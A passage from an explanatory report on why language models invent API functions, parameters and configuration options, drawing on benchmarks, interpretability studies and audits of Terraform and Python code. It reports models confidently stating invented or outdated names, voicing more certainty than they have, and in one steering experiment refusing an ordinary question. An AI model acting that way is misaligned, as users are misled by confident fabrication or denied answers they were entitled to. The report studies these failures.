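| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

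The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which seems to be a mistake, since the formula gives 3. Several large exams have used similar penalties, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

The argument about grading is weaker than the mathematics before it. The paper proves that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but does not measure how much this grading has influenced any particular model's training. Companies also use their own tests and graders, which are mostly unpublished.

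In programming, developers may not always be right to discourage guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, notes that attempts that might fail can be useful when coding new features. An agent that runs its code straight away may lose only a few seconds to an invented function. The same guess does much more harm in a chat answer that nobody tests, or in a configuration file where an unknown key has no visible effect.

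### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions in fields that include law, health and software engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half the cases where it failed to give the correct one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

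| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% | November 2026 |

The rates for the two Google models are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the two rates for OpenAI's models are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

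A model with a high hallucination rate can still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test when it came out, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. Which of two earlier models ranks higher depends on the grading rule. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the most of any model at the time. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score of 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly, and mostly declined to answer the rest.

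Fable 5.1 leads by about 9 points on accuracy alone, but Carbon leads by 8 on the net score, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with t = 0.5. With t = 0.9, Carbon would score about 17 points per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about −130, although a model told about such a penalty might guess less.

These figures are good evidence that current models differ widely in how readily they guess, and that a model can know a great deal without guessing often. They cover all subjects together, so they do not give the rate at which a model invents parameters. They also cannot show that grading caused the differences. The comparison between models is slightly uneven, because a more accurate model has fewer questions it did not answer correctly, and those are probably harder.

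Some rankings have begun to reward models for not guessing. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its overall Intelligence Index on accuracy on this test and another 5% on a low hallucination rate. Under those weights, one more guess would raise the score of a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate only if the guess had more than about a 59% chance of being right.

### Objections and limits

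The original theory leaves open whether a developer could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026) examined this in *Innovation*. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. All the training statements are true in their framework, so a model can hallucinate only if it innovates. They prove that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated, as long as true statements are rare and unseen statements are all equally likely to be true.

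Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones. A model that innovates, meaning it produces statements outside its training data, then hallucinates with a probability of at least 99.9%. With a probability of at least 95%, at least 98% of the statements it produces outside its training data are false. The proof does not depend on the size of the training set, so more data alone does not help a model that continues to innovate. More data may leave fewer facts unseen, however, and a model might also innovate less as a result.

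Taken literally, this result would make every new program a hallucination, because its exact text is not in the training data. For software, the result makes sense only for individual names, and even there it is too pessimistic, because conventions make some unseen names much more likely than others. The paper's experiment provides little evidence that the result applies to software. It used very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review. New texts and failures rose together, but a garbled review differs from a plausible function that does not exist.

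Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback could reduce hallucination without ending innovation. This seems especially relevant to software, because a Python interpreter raises an error for `sort_values` as soon as the line runs, whereas there is usually no way to look up what a stranger had for lunch.

The theory explains least about names that are uncommon but not unique. It gives no reason why a model must fail on a function that occurs 11 to 100 times in its training data. Yet both StarCoder2 models often failed on such functions in CloudAPIBench, the smaller one more often than the larger, even though the frequency counts came from their own training collection. The singleton bound does not depend on model size, so the gap between the two models suggests that limited capacity is a factor. Another likely factor is that a function can occur fifty times while one of its optional parameters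 occurs once or never. The singleton argument might still apply to that parameter, but none of the theoretical papers counts parameters or configuration values.

The theory also does not account for errors about information in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because checking the document would expose the mistake. Yet the small models in the Huawei study made many such errors even with the valid function names in the prompt. Documentation also does not fully remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to find the answer.

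## Whether models can tell that they are guessing, and whether they say so

A model that invents a parameter may still show signs of guessing. Researchers have looked for these signs in the probabilities of the words it produces, in its internal activity, and in its answers. These signs can disagree. For example, a model can give a name a low probability and still include it in an answer without expressing doubt.

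### The least certain piece of a name

The software that runs a language model can report the probability of every token the model produced. Jain and colleagues defined a confidence score for each call in CloudAPIBench as the lowest probability among the tokens in the function's name.

The table shows how the score works. Both names come from CloudAPIBench, but the probabilities are made up for illustration.

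| Name the model writes | Probability of each piece | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add_user_to_group` (real) | `add` 0.97, `_user` 0.98, `_to` 0.99, `_group` 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| `get_latest_upgrade_details` (invented) | `get` 0.96, `_latest` 0.44, `_upgrade` 0.95, `_details` 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In the invented name, the model is guessing only at `_latest`. The remaining pieces follow easily from that word and the comment in the task, so they get high probabilities and raise the mean. A cut-off of 0.8 for doubtful names would flag this one if applied to the minimum probability, but not if applied to the mean. The minimum is the better measure because a single wrong piece is enough to make a name nonexistent.

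The score leaves out the call's arguments because a low probability there often means only that several values would work equally well, as when the programmer can choose any label.

Jain and colleagues found a strong correlation between this score and valid calls in a range of code models. They also used the score to decide when to fetch documentation, which they did if the function was missing from a list of all AWS and Azure functions or the score was below 0.8. For GPT-4o, about 135 of the 267 low-frequency calls met this rule, but 164 were invalid. So at least 29 invalid calls had an existing function name and a score of 0.8 or more. Those calls must have had the wrong arguments or used a real function that does something else. The score only covers the function's name, so it can miss an invented parameter on a familiar function.

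The score also misses cases where the model overgeneralises confidently, such as the earlier `timeout` guess, which had a probability of 90% even where it was wrong. A low score is therefore good evidence of a guess, but a name with a high score may still not exist.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, found a similar advantage for the minimum token probability when 14 open models revised existing code. Most tokens in a revision had high probabilities, so an average hid the few that were much lower. For bug repairs that had to match the known fix exactly, the scores of right and wrong repairs differed by 0.13 to 0.26 with the minimum, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 with averages for most models.

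When the models had to act on reviewers' comments, averages ranked right and wrong revisions slightly more accurately than the minimum did. Lin and colleagues point out that these comments often allow several correct edits, so a low probability need not mean that the model lacks knowledge. API names usually allow only one correct answer, so the minimum should suit them well.

Token probabilities are a much weaker guide to whether code works. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) looked at GPT-4o's solutions to 1,368 programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, they had stronger models repair it with as few changes as possible and counted the changed lines as wrong. If no repair succeeded, they compared the solution with a reference solution where one existed. GPT-4o's token probabilities were higher for a randomly chosen correct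 line than for a randomly chosen wrong one 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, was 55%. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) describes earlier studies with the same outcome.

This is consistent with the result for API names, because a line can contain only real names and still be wrong, for example by using `>` where it needs `>=`. Whether a name exists is a narrower question, closer to what the model learned from repetition.

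According to Lin and colleagues, earlier research links larger models and longer pretraining to better calibration, but extensive later training often makes calibration worse. The calibration that Kalai and colleagues derive in their theory may therefore not hold for the chat assistants people use. Some companies also withhold token probabilities, so their users cannot compute the score.

### Internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

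A model's internal state can also show whether it recognises what the user is asking about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this with basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, for facts about each. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the cases in between.

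A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers think that many concepts correspond to directions, which are fixed patterns of numbers that the model adds to the list in larger or smaller amounts. These patterns overlap, so they are hard to tell apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates them by learning a large dictionary of directions and rewriting each list as a sum of just a few.

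Ferrando and colleagues searched the dictionary for directions that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. They found directions of both kinds that worked for all four types of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The clearest ones were in the middle layers of the model.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers strengthened one of them, a technique called steering, while the chat version of Gemma 2 processed 100 questions about unknown entities.

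- With more of the "unknown" direction, the 2-billion-parameter model declined to answer almost every question. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player.
- With more of the "known" direction, it refused slightly less often. Without steering, it had declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but now it invented an answer.
- When the researchers removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights altogether, refusals fell sharply.

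The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The directions came from the base model, which had received no chat training, so chat training seems to build on a signal the base model already has.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer, but recognising a name switches this default off. The model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When Anthropic's researchers activated the model's "known answer" features, it said that Batkin plays chess.

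The mechanism can also misfire without interference, when the model recognises a name but has little other information about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall a suitable paper. When the researchers strongly damped the recognition features, the model eventually declined to answer. These interventions had to be large compared with normal activity, so the mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

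### What carries over to function names

Neither of these studies tested functions or parameters, but the Karpathy case suggests how a model might invent them. A question about an API usually involves at least two names, the library and the function or option the user needs, and a famous library may have obscure options. If recognising the library is enough to switch off the refusal, the model will guess the option. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the fact that models invent options for well-known libraries.

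The parallel is also weaker because a question about an athlete contains the athlete's name, so the model has a chance to recognise it before starting to answer. In a programming request, the user often describes a task, and the model has to come up with the API or property name that it may get wrong.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured when an internal signal of an invented parameter appears during tool calls, in which a model calls other software and has to supply parameters. The researchers trained a detector to judge from the model's internal state whether a parameter has any basis in the tool's specification, and tracked its output over 500 examples. The average probability it gave that something was ungrounded was about 20% before the call and 16% after the model had chosen the tool. It rose to 95% immediately after the model wrote the invented parameter name.

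The signal came too late to stop the model from writing the name, but early enough to stop the call. It may not work as well for names the model recalls from memory. Models usually have a tool's specification in their input, so the detector may have picked up a mismatch with that text rather than a gap in what the model learned.

Attempts to read the correctness of whole programs from internal signals have had less success. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied Ferrando and colleagues' method to short Python exercises with Gemma 2 2B. They found a direction that predicts wrong programs with an F1 score of 0.821. (F1 combines the share of wrong programs that are flagged with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) They call this reliable, but the score makes the predictions look better than they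 are. Flagging every program as wrong would score 0.82 if 70% of the programs were wrong, which is consistent with the published figures. Another measure, which does not depend on the share of wrong programs, was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Steering towards correct code fixed 4% of the wrong programs and broke 15% of the right ones.

Gros and Devanbu trained probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state whether a piece of code is wrong. GPT-4o's internal state is not public, so for its code they used the states of small open models given the same code. These probes ranked a correct line above a wrong one 76% to 78% of the time. On functions from real GitHub projects, the rate fell to between 63% and 66% for probes trained only on the other problems. A probe that works on textbook exercises may therefore be of little use for an unfamiliar library.

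A simpler method is to have the model answer several times and compare the results. On the same GitHub functions, Gros and Devanbu got 75% by checking which parts of GPT-4o's code recurred in five further attempts. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) also compared internal signals with repeated attempts for tool calls. The internal signals caught more bad calls, but repeated attempts were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms.

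Asking the same question several times requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone can try it in a chat window. It reveals guessing when the answers vary, as they did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. It would miss the `timeout` guess, because the model would repeat that answer nearly every time.

### What the model tells the user

These signals don't help users who aren't told about them. When asked about `dotenv-vault-lite`, the made-up package described earlier, 16 of the 17 models that Dasu and colleagues tested treated it as real.

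Asking a model whether it knows something does not reliably reveal whether it does. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, and told it to answer yes or no. The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the recognition directions shifted the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly. The model has an internal signal that separates known from unknown names fairly well, but that signal has little effect on its answer when it is asked.

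Gros and Devanbu asked GPT-4o to reason about its own code and rate its confidence in each line from 0 to 1. Across all the problems, a correct line got a higher rating than a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 61% when token probabilities were used instead. But as estimates of the chance that a line was correct, the ratings had a larger error than giving every line the same average rating would have had.

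The ratings were also least useful on code from real projects, where a developer would most need them. They reached 63% on functions from real GitHub projects, compared with 94% on HumanEval+, a set of short textbook-style exercises. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current models may judge their own code better. The test covered all kinds of mistakes, so it does not show how well a model can identify an invented name.

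### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks a model to mention uncertainty when this should affect what the user does. For questions with a clear answer, it ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
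4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading, by contrast, gives the last three the same score of zero.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also faults unnecessary warnings and caveats. By either document's standard, confidently stating an invented option is a serious failure, and hedging about `sort_keys` would be a minor one. Both documents describe what the companies want from their models, so they are not evidence of what the models do.

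### Two ways to hedge

Suppose a developer wants Docker Compose to limit a service's log files to 10 MB each, keep three of them and compress the old ones. The two answers below are made up for illustration. The first marks the one option the model is unsure of:

```
logging:
  driver: json-file
  options:
    max-size: "10m"
    max-file: "3"
    compress: "true"   # unsure of this name
```

> `max-size` and `max-file` are standard options for this driver. I'm not certain the compression option is called `compress`. The Compose schema accepts any option name here, so you would need to check this one in Docker's list of `json-file` options.

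The second answer has the same settings without the comment, followed by a blanket disclaimer:

> Please note that configuration options may vary between versions. Always consult the official documentation and test your configuration before using it in production.

Docker documents `compress` for this driver, so the doubt in the first answer was unnecessary and made the developer look up the name once. If the name had been wrong, the same lookup would have caught it, and the comment would have stayed with the setting when the developer copied it into a file.

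The disclaimer in the second answer is true, but it would be equally true of any other configuration. The developer is left to check every option or none, and many will probably check none. A model that adds this disclaimer to every answer technically expresses uncertainty, but the reader still can't tell where the risk is.

### The cost of hedging on what the model knows

Specific hedges can also do harm if they mark the wrong names. A developer who looks up five marked options and finds all five in the documentation may well ignore the sixth. How often this happens depends on how well the model can tell when it is guessing and on how often it invents names.

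Suppose a signal flags 80% of invented names and 10% of real ones. These rates and the shares of invented names in the table are hypothetical.

| Per 1,000 names | Popular library | Obscure library |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 50 | 600 |
| Invented names flagged | 40 | 480 |
| Real names flagged | 95 | 40 |
| Share of warnings that are justified | 30% | 92% |

The same signal produces mostly false alarms for the popular library and mostly justified warnings for the obscure one. Making a model more hesitant about everything would therefore be a poor solution, since most of the added warnings for popular software would be unnecessary. Ferrando and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when they steered Gemma 2 into declining a question about a famous player.

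CloudAPIBench figures suggest that warnings can be much better targeted than that. Jain and colleagues' rule, which combined the confidence score with a list of existing functions, flagged only about 7 of GPT-4o's 205 high-frequency calls, but about half of its low-frequency ones. If an assistant warned about the same calls, a developer who mostly uses common functions would rarely see a warning.

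## Audits of generated configuration and code: invented, misplaced or out of date

Many of the wrong names that models supply could be outdated. If most of them were, newer training data would largely solve the problem, and rarity would matter less than the frequency benchmarks suggest. An audit can test this explanation by checking whether each rejected name in the generated files ever existed.

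### A Terraform audit

The most detailed audit of this kind concerns Terraform, a tool that sets up servers, networks and other cloud services from text files. Each file lists resources, such as a database or a DNS record. A resource has arguments, which are named settings, and blocks, which group further arguments. A plug-in called a provider defines the resources, arguments and blocks available for a given cloud. The AWS provider has more than 1,000 resource types.

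The tasks come from IaC-Eval, a benchmark that Kon and colleagues published in 2024. Each task describes infrastructure in plain English, and the model has to write the Terraform file for it. GPT-4 solved only 19.36% of them, compared with 86.6% of a set of Python exercises, according to *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026). Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of that gap. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, ran the benchmark's reference solutions and found that only 59% passed Terraform's planning stage, in which Terraform works out what it would create. They repaired the reference files, corrected 117 of the 458 scripts that check whether a file meets the task's requirements, and replaced AWS with an emulator.

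They then gave all 458 tasks to GPT-4o. Terraform rejected 288 of its files (62.9%). Of the other 170, 124 met the task's requirements, for an overall success rate of 27.1%. The rejected files produced 774 errors, with a median of two per file and a maximum of 17.

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Argument that the resource or block does not accept | 326 |
| Required argument left out | 140 |
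| Block that is not supported | 104 |
| Required block left out | 64 |
| Resource type that does not exist | 44 |
| Other conflicts with the schema | 53 |
| Missing files, provider setup and versions | 31 |
| Broken syntax | 12 |

About 94% of the errors were schema conflicts, and fewer than 2% were syntax errors. GPT-4o had evidently learned what a Terraform file looks like much better than what each resource accepts. The two largest kinds of schema error were unsupported arguments, which may be invented, and missing arguments, which included ordinary ones such as `name` and `vpc_id`.

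### Checking rejected names against the changelog

Nekrasov and colleagues tested the staleness explanation with the AWS provider's changelog, which lists the changes in each version. A program took the resource type and the rejected name from each error message, then searched the changelog from June 2017 to April 2025 for an entry that mentioned both. If the entry contained the word "deprecated" (marked for removal), the program classed the name as deprecated. It classed all other names as never documented, or "hallucinated" in the paper's terms.

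By this method, only 17 of the 326 unsupported arguments (5.2%) and 2 of the 104 unsupported blocks had been deprecated. None of the 44 unsupported resource types had. A provider can also make an argument required after a model's training ends, so the researchers checked the omissions too, but only two omissions matched such a change.

The result is strong evidence that GPT-4o was not simply repeating old Terraform code. It is much weaker evidence that the other 95% of the arguments were invented. A changelog records only changes, so an argument that has been in the provider unchanged since the beginning may have no entry. If a model puts such an argument in the wrong block, Terraform rejects it, the program finds no deprecation, and a real name is classed as hallucinated.

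The paper's own example of an unsupported argument is probably a case of this. GPT-4o was setting up a weighted DNS record, one of several that share traffic in fixed proportions, and Terraform rejected the argument `set_identifier` in the resource `aws_route53_record`. The AWS provider's documentation lists `set_identifier` as an argument of exactly this resource, and weighted records require it. It belongs directly under the resource, beside the block that sets the weight. The made-up fragment below shows the right position and the likely wrong one:

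```
resource "aws_route53_record" "weighted_record" {
  set_identifier = "replica-1"     # accepted

  weighted_routing_policy {
    weight         = 50
    set_identifier = "replica-1"   # rejected
  }
}
```

Terraform's error message names the outer resource even when the mistake is in a block inside it, so the message is consistent with the second position. It is hard to see why else Terraform would have rejected the argument. This is a misplaced detail, like `max_attempts` written directly under a Compose service, and a programmer could fix it by moving one line.

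The number of misplaced arguments among the 326 is unknown. The researchers could have counted them by searching for each rejected name in the full schema of its resource, including nested blocks. They extracted these schemas for a later part of the study, where giving them to the model raised the share of files that Terraform accepted from 37.1% to 75.3%. The figure for resource types is more reliable because resource types are not nested inside other blocks. Some of the 44 could still be names of real data sources, which look up existing infrastructure and are declared with a different keyword, but most are probably invented.

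The changelog test was also lenient, because the AWS provider can have removed hardly anything between the end of GPT-4o's training and the test. The provider normally removes deprecated elements only in a major release. The last one before the study was in May 2023, and GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023. The study therefore cannot show how often a model uses names that a provider removed after its training. Names that the provider had deprecated but not yet removed would still have passed. Some of these appeared in the next stage of checking, where 10 of the 42 classified mismatches between file and task involved an outdated or deprecated resource.

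Nekrasov and colleagues suggest two sources for the names that never existed. One is overgeneralisation from common resources to similar ones. The other is specific to Terraform, where programmers often wrap resources in modules, reusable templates whose settings they can name however they like. Public Terraform code is therefore full of argument-like names that no provider defines, and a model trained on it may use a module's setting as though it belonged to the resource. The module explanation is plausible, but they do not trace any invented argument to a module.

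### A common resource in place of a rare one

In one task, GPT-4o had to create "a serverless MSK cluster with 3 broker nodes". MSK is Amazon's service for Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, and brokers are the servers that store the messages. The reference answer uses `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`, but GPT-4o used the more common, ordinary resource, `aws_msk_cluster`. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute this to overgeneralisation. `aws_msk_cluster` exists and its arguments were valid, so neither would cause Terraform to reject the file.

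The task in this example contradicts itself, so the example is less clear than it seems. In a serverless cluster, Amazon manages the brokers, and `aws_msk_serverless_cluster` has no argument for setting how many there are. Only the ordinary resource can have three broker nodes. GPT-4o may have fallen back on the common name or followed the more specific half of the request. The best answer would have pointed out the conflict.

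Another of the paper's examples overstates the harm. GPT-4o left out `tier = "WebServer"` in a configuration file for an environment in Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS service that runs web applications. `WebServer` is the default for that argument, so the file would have worked as intended.

More recent models do better on Terraform, at least for common services. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) used 17 scenarios from IaC-Eval, all about file storage, encryption keys or private networks on AWS. Each model wrote 510 files. Terraform's validation command, which checks a file against the provider's schema, accepted 85.3% of the files from GPT-5.4, 80.4% from Claude Opus 4 and 78.6% from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

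These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 37.1%, which covers 458 tasks and includes the planning stage. The scenarios also seem fairly easy, since WizardCoder-33B, a much older open model, reached 77.8%. The share of files rejected is not a rate of invention either, because a file can fail validation for other reasons. At the planning stage, 346 of 413 failures had nothing to do with invented names, because the file declared its own variable and never gave it a value.

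### Imports in fast-changing Python frameworks

The audit of 100 Python files for LangChain and similar frameworks, by Majdoub and colleagues, produced a very different picture. Two people checked each file independently against the official documentation and an existing program that did the same job. They agreed closely and found 228 import errors in all:

- 93 imports of a real component from the wrong path
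- 79 missing imports
- 28 imports of something nonexistent
- 17 deprecated imports
- 11 imports that the program never used

Many of the wrong import paths are probably old ones, so outdated imports are probably more common than the count of deprecated imports suggests. That count is 17 out of 228, a share almost as low as that of deprecated arguments in the Terraform audit. The paper's example of a wrong path is importing `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models`, which was correct until LangChain's maintainers moved the component to a separate package, `langchain_openai`. By the definitions used here, that path is an outdated detail. The share of outdated imports is therefore between 7% (the deprecated ones alone) and 48% (if all the wrong paths were once correct).

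One model invented a component, `OpenAIGym`, and tried to import it from OpenAI's Python library. The name looks like a blend of the company's name and OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for training software agents that OpenAI released separately in 2016.

Majdoub and colleagues also counted errors in a second set of 300 tasks, based on programs that developers had created or maintained since June 2025. The table shows the results when the models worked without documentation. Adding documentation and automatic checks roughly halved the errors at best.

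| Model | All import errors | Invented | Wrong path | Deprecated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 168 | 28 (17%) | 35 (21%) | 49 (29%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 196 | 31 (16%) | 41 (21%) | 69 (35%) |
| Qwen3 | 212 | 37 (17%) | 54 (25%) | 62 (29%) |
| Mistral | 302 | 20 (7%) | 89 (29%) | 102 (34%) |
| Llama 3 | 339 | 48 (14%) | 103 (30%) | 91 (27%) |

Deprecated imports are a much larger share here than in the first 100 files. The newer tasks may explain some of this, but the same import could also reasonably be classed as either "wrong path" or "deprecated". Together, these two categories account for about half of GPT-5's errors and more than half of every other model's. GPT-5 had far fewer of these errors than Mistral but slightly more inventions, so a stronger model does not necessarily invent less.

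### Why the two audits disagree

The main reason is probably how fast the software changes. The AWS provider rarely removes anything and announces removals well in advance. LangChain's components move much more often, so a model trained on two-year-old code can repeat many outdated paths.

The audits also examined different kinds of names. Majdoub and colleagues looked only at imports. A framework has a few dozen common imports, which appear at the top of thousands of public programs. These lines are usually frequent in a model's training data, even if the old version is more frequent than the new one. An AWS file can use arguments from more than 1,000 resource types, many of them obscure. An import audit would also miss an invented parameter further down in the program, where the frequency benchmarks suggest many inventions occur.

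The classifications widen the gap further. The Terraform study counts everything that isn't deprecated as hallucinated, so misplaced details are counted as invented. The Python study counts former paths as wrong paths, so it misses some of the outdated details. If both sets of files were classified the same way, the Python code would probably still have more outdated names and the Terraform code more invented ones, but the contrast would be smaller.

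### Code for a particular version

A model can produce an outdated name because the library changed after training ended. The training data also mixes many versions of the same library, and a model may confuse them even if the data includes every version.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem, with 328 Python tasks in 26 libraries. Each task specifies the library version that the code must work with. The versions came out between 2014 and 2023, so most fall within the training period of the models tested. The largest commercial models of early 2025 still solved about half the tasks. OpenAI's o1 did best with 51.2%, and GPT-4o reached 49.1%.

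One task is to draw a violin plot, a type of chart, with version 0.13.0 of the library seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with `bw=1.5`. That parameter was normal in earlier versions, but 0.13.0 deprecated it in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, and code that uses it fails the benchmark's test. The tests also fail code with ordinary bugs, so the 50% is an upper limit on version mistakes.

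*Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, working in OpenAI's Codex tool, on Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. The model solved 67.3% of the tasks for version 0.43, 25.3% for version 1.3 and 82.0% for version 2.0. A model that was merely out of date should do best with old versions and worst with the newest. GPT-5.4 often wrote code in the newest style even when the task asked for version 1.3, so its knowledge was fairly current, but it mixed up the versions.

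Audits based on error messages miss outdated code that still runs. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) measured this on tasks with known deprecated functions. Its baseline model passed 30.49% of the tasks when deprecated functions were allowed and 21.95% when they were not. More than a quarter of the solutions that passed under the looser rule depended on functions that the library's maintainers planned to drop.

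### Looking up every version

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, avoided the main weakness of the changelog method. For 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, they recorded which public functions existed and what parameters each one accepted. They built these records from the official documentation and from the installed libraries themselves. A program could then place every wrong answer in one of three groups by looking it up:

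- **Invalid**: a real function in the requested version, but not the right one.
- **Anachronistic**: a function or parameter that exists only in other versions.
- **Unknown**: a name that appears in none of the recorded versions.

The models, which included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, had to answer in one step, without tools or extended reasoning. When they had to choose a function, they gave a negligible number of anachronistic answers. Most errors were invalid or unknown. Both kinds became less common from one GPT generation to the next, and unknown names declined faster.

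Cipollone and colleagues warn that the lack of anachronistic functions does not mean the models understood versions. When unsure, the models tended to choose common functions that exist in nearly every version. The MSK example was supposed to illustrate the same behaviour, but the evidence for it is better here.

The results for parameters were different. When models had to recall a function's complete signature for a given version, generally 6% to 14% of their answers were anachronistic and 7% to 42% were unknown, depending on the library and the model. Some of the unknown parameters may be valid, because some functions have a catch-all such as `**kwargs`. Even so, both kinds of error are common for parameters, and fabrication may well be the more common, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that temporal confusion, not fabrication, drives the errors.

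The researchers also compared stable functions, whose signatures stayed the same in all the versions, with evolving ones. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 out of 100 on a combined measure for stable functions and 86.4 for evolving ones. Qwen3.5 397B, a large open model, scored 80.2 and 68.9. Naming the required version in the prompt did not help, but describing what the function should do improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Extended reasoning raised the scores of the three models the researchers retested, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened with newer releases.

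The gap shows that models have more trouble with an API when it changes, but it doesn't separate the effect of staleness from that of rarity. Scores on evolving functions were lowest for the most recent releases, and recent functions and parameters have also had less time to appear in public code. How close a release was to the end of a model's training data did not explain the pattern, which counts against staleness alone as the cause. The pattern is consistent with the idea that models need many examples of each new form before they reliably use it instead of the old one.

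### Tests for unfamiliar projects

*XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of unit tests, the small programs developers write to check single functions, and it reports results by language. It uses 3,642 functions from real projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. In the standard setting, models received only the function and an outline of its class, and had to write a test that would run inside the project.

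The table's second column gives the share of all generated tests that failed with what the researchers call API hallucination, averaged over Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The other columns break those failures down.

| Language | API hallucination | Library not found | Function not found | Wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 48% | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| Julia | 48% | 33% | 34% | 33% |
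| Ruby | 42% | 77% | 19% | 3% |
| PHP | 36% | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Go | 19% | 23% | 71% | 6% |

These rates are very high for models from late 2025, but "hallucination" is applied broadly here. A program assigned the label by matching patterns in error messages, and it treated any undefined name as fabricated. The models had not seen the rest of the project. If a test imports a real module under a slightly wrong path, or uses a real package that the project has not installed, the error looks the same as one from an invented library. Majdoub and colleagues would have classified some of these cases as "wrong path". As with Huawei's internal code, some failures are due more to missing context than to rarity.

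The benchmark provides almost no evidence about how often generated code is out of date. Its remaining category, mainly deprecated APIs, accounts for less than 1% of the hallucinations in every language, but the program had no version history, so it could not distinguish removed functions from invented ones.

The language differences are also hard to interpret. Rust is much more widely used than Julia but has the same hallucination rate. In Go, a quarter of the tests failed with syntax or compilation errors instead, some of which may have hidden a wrong name. When the models could see the whole source file, the rate fell to 36% in Rust and 14% in Go, but rose to 41% in PHP. The PHP rate may have risen because fewer tests then failed with syntax errors, so more ran far enough to reach a missing name.

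### Other configuration formats

Evidence on configuration outside Terraform is much thinner, and most of it concerns faults other than invention.

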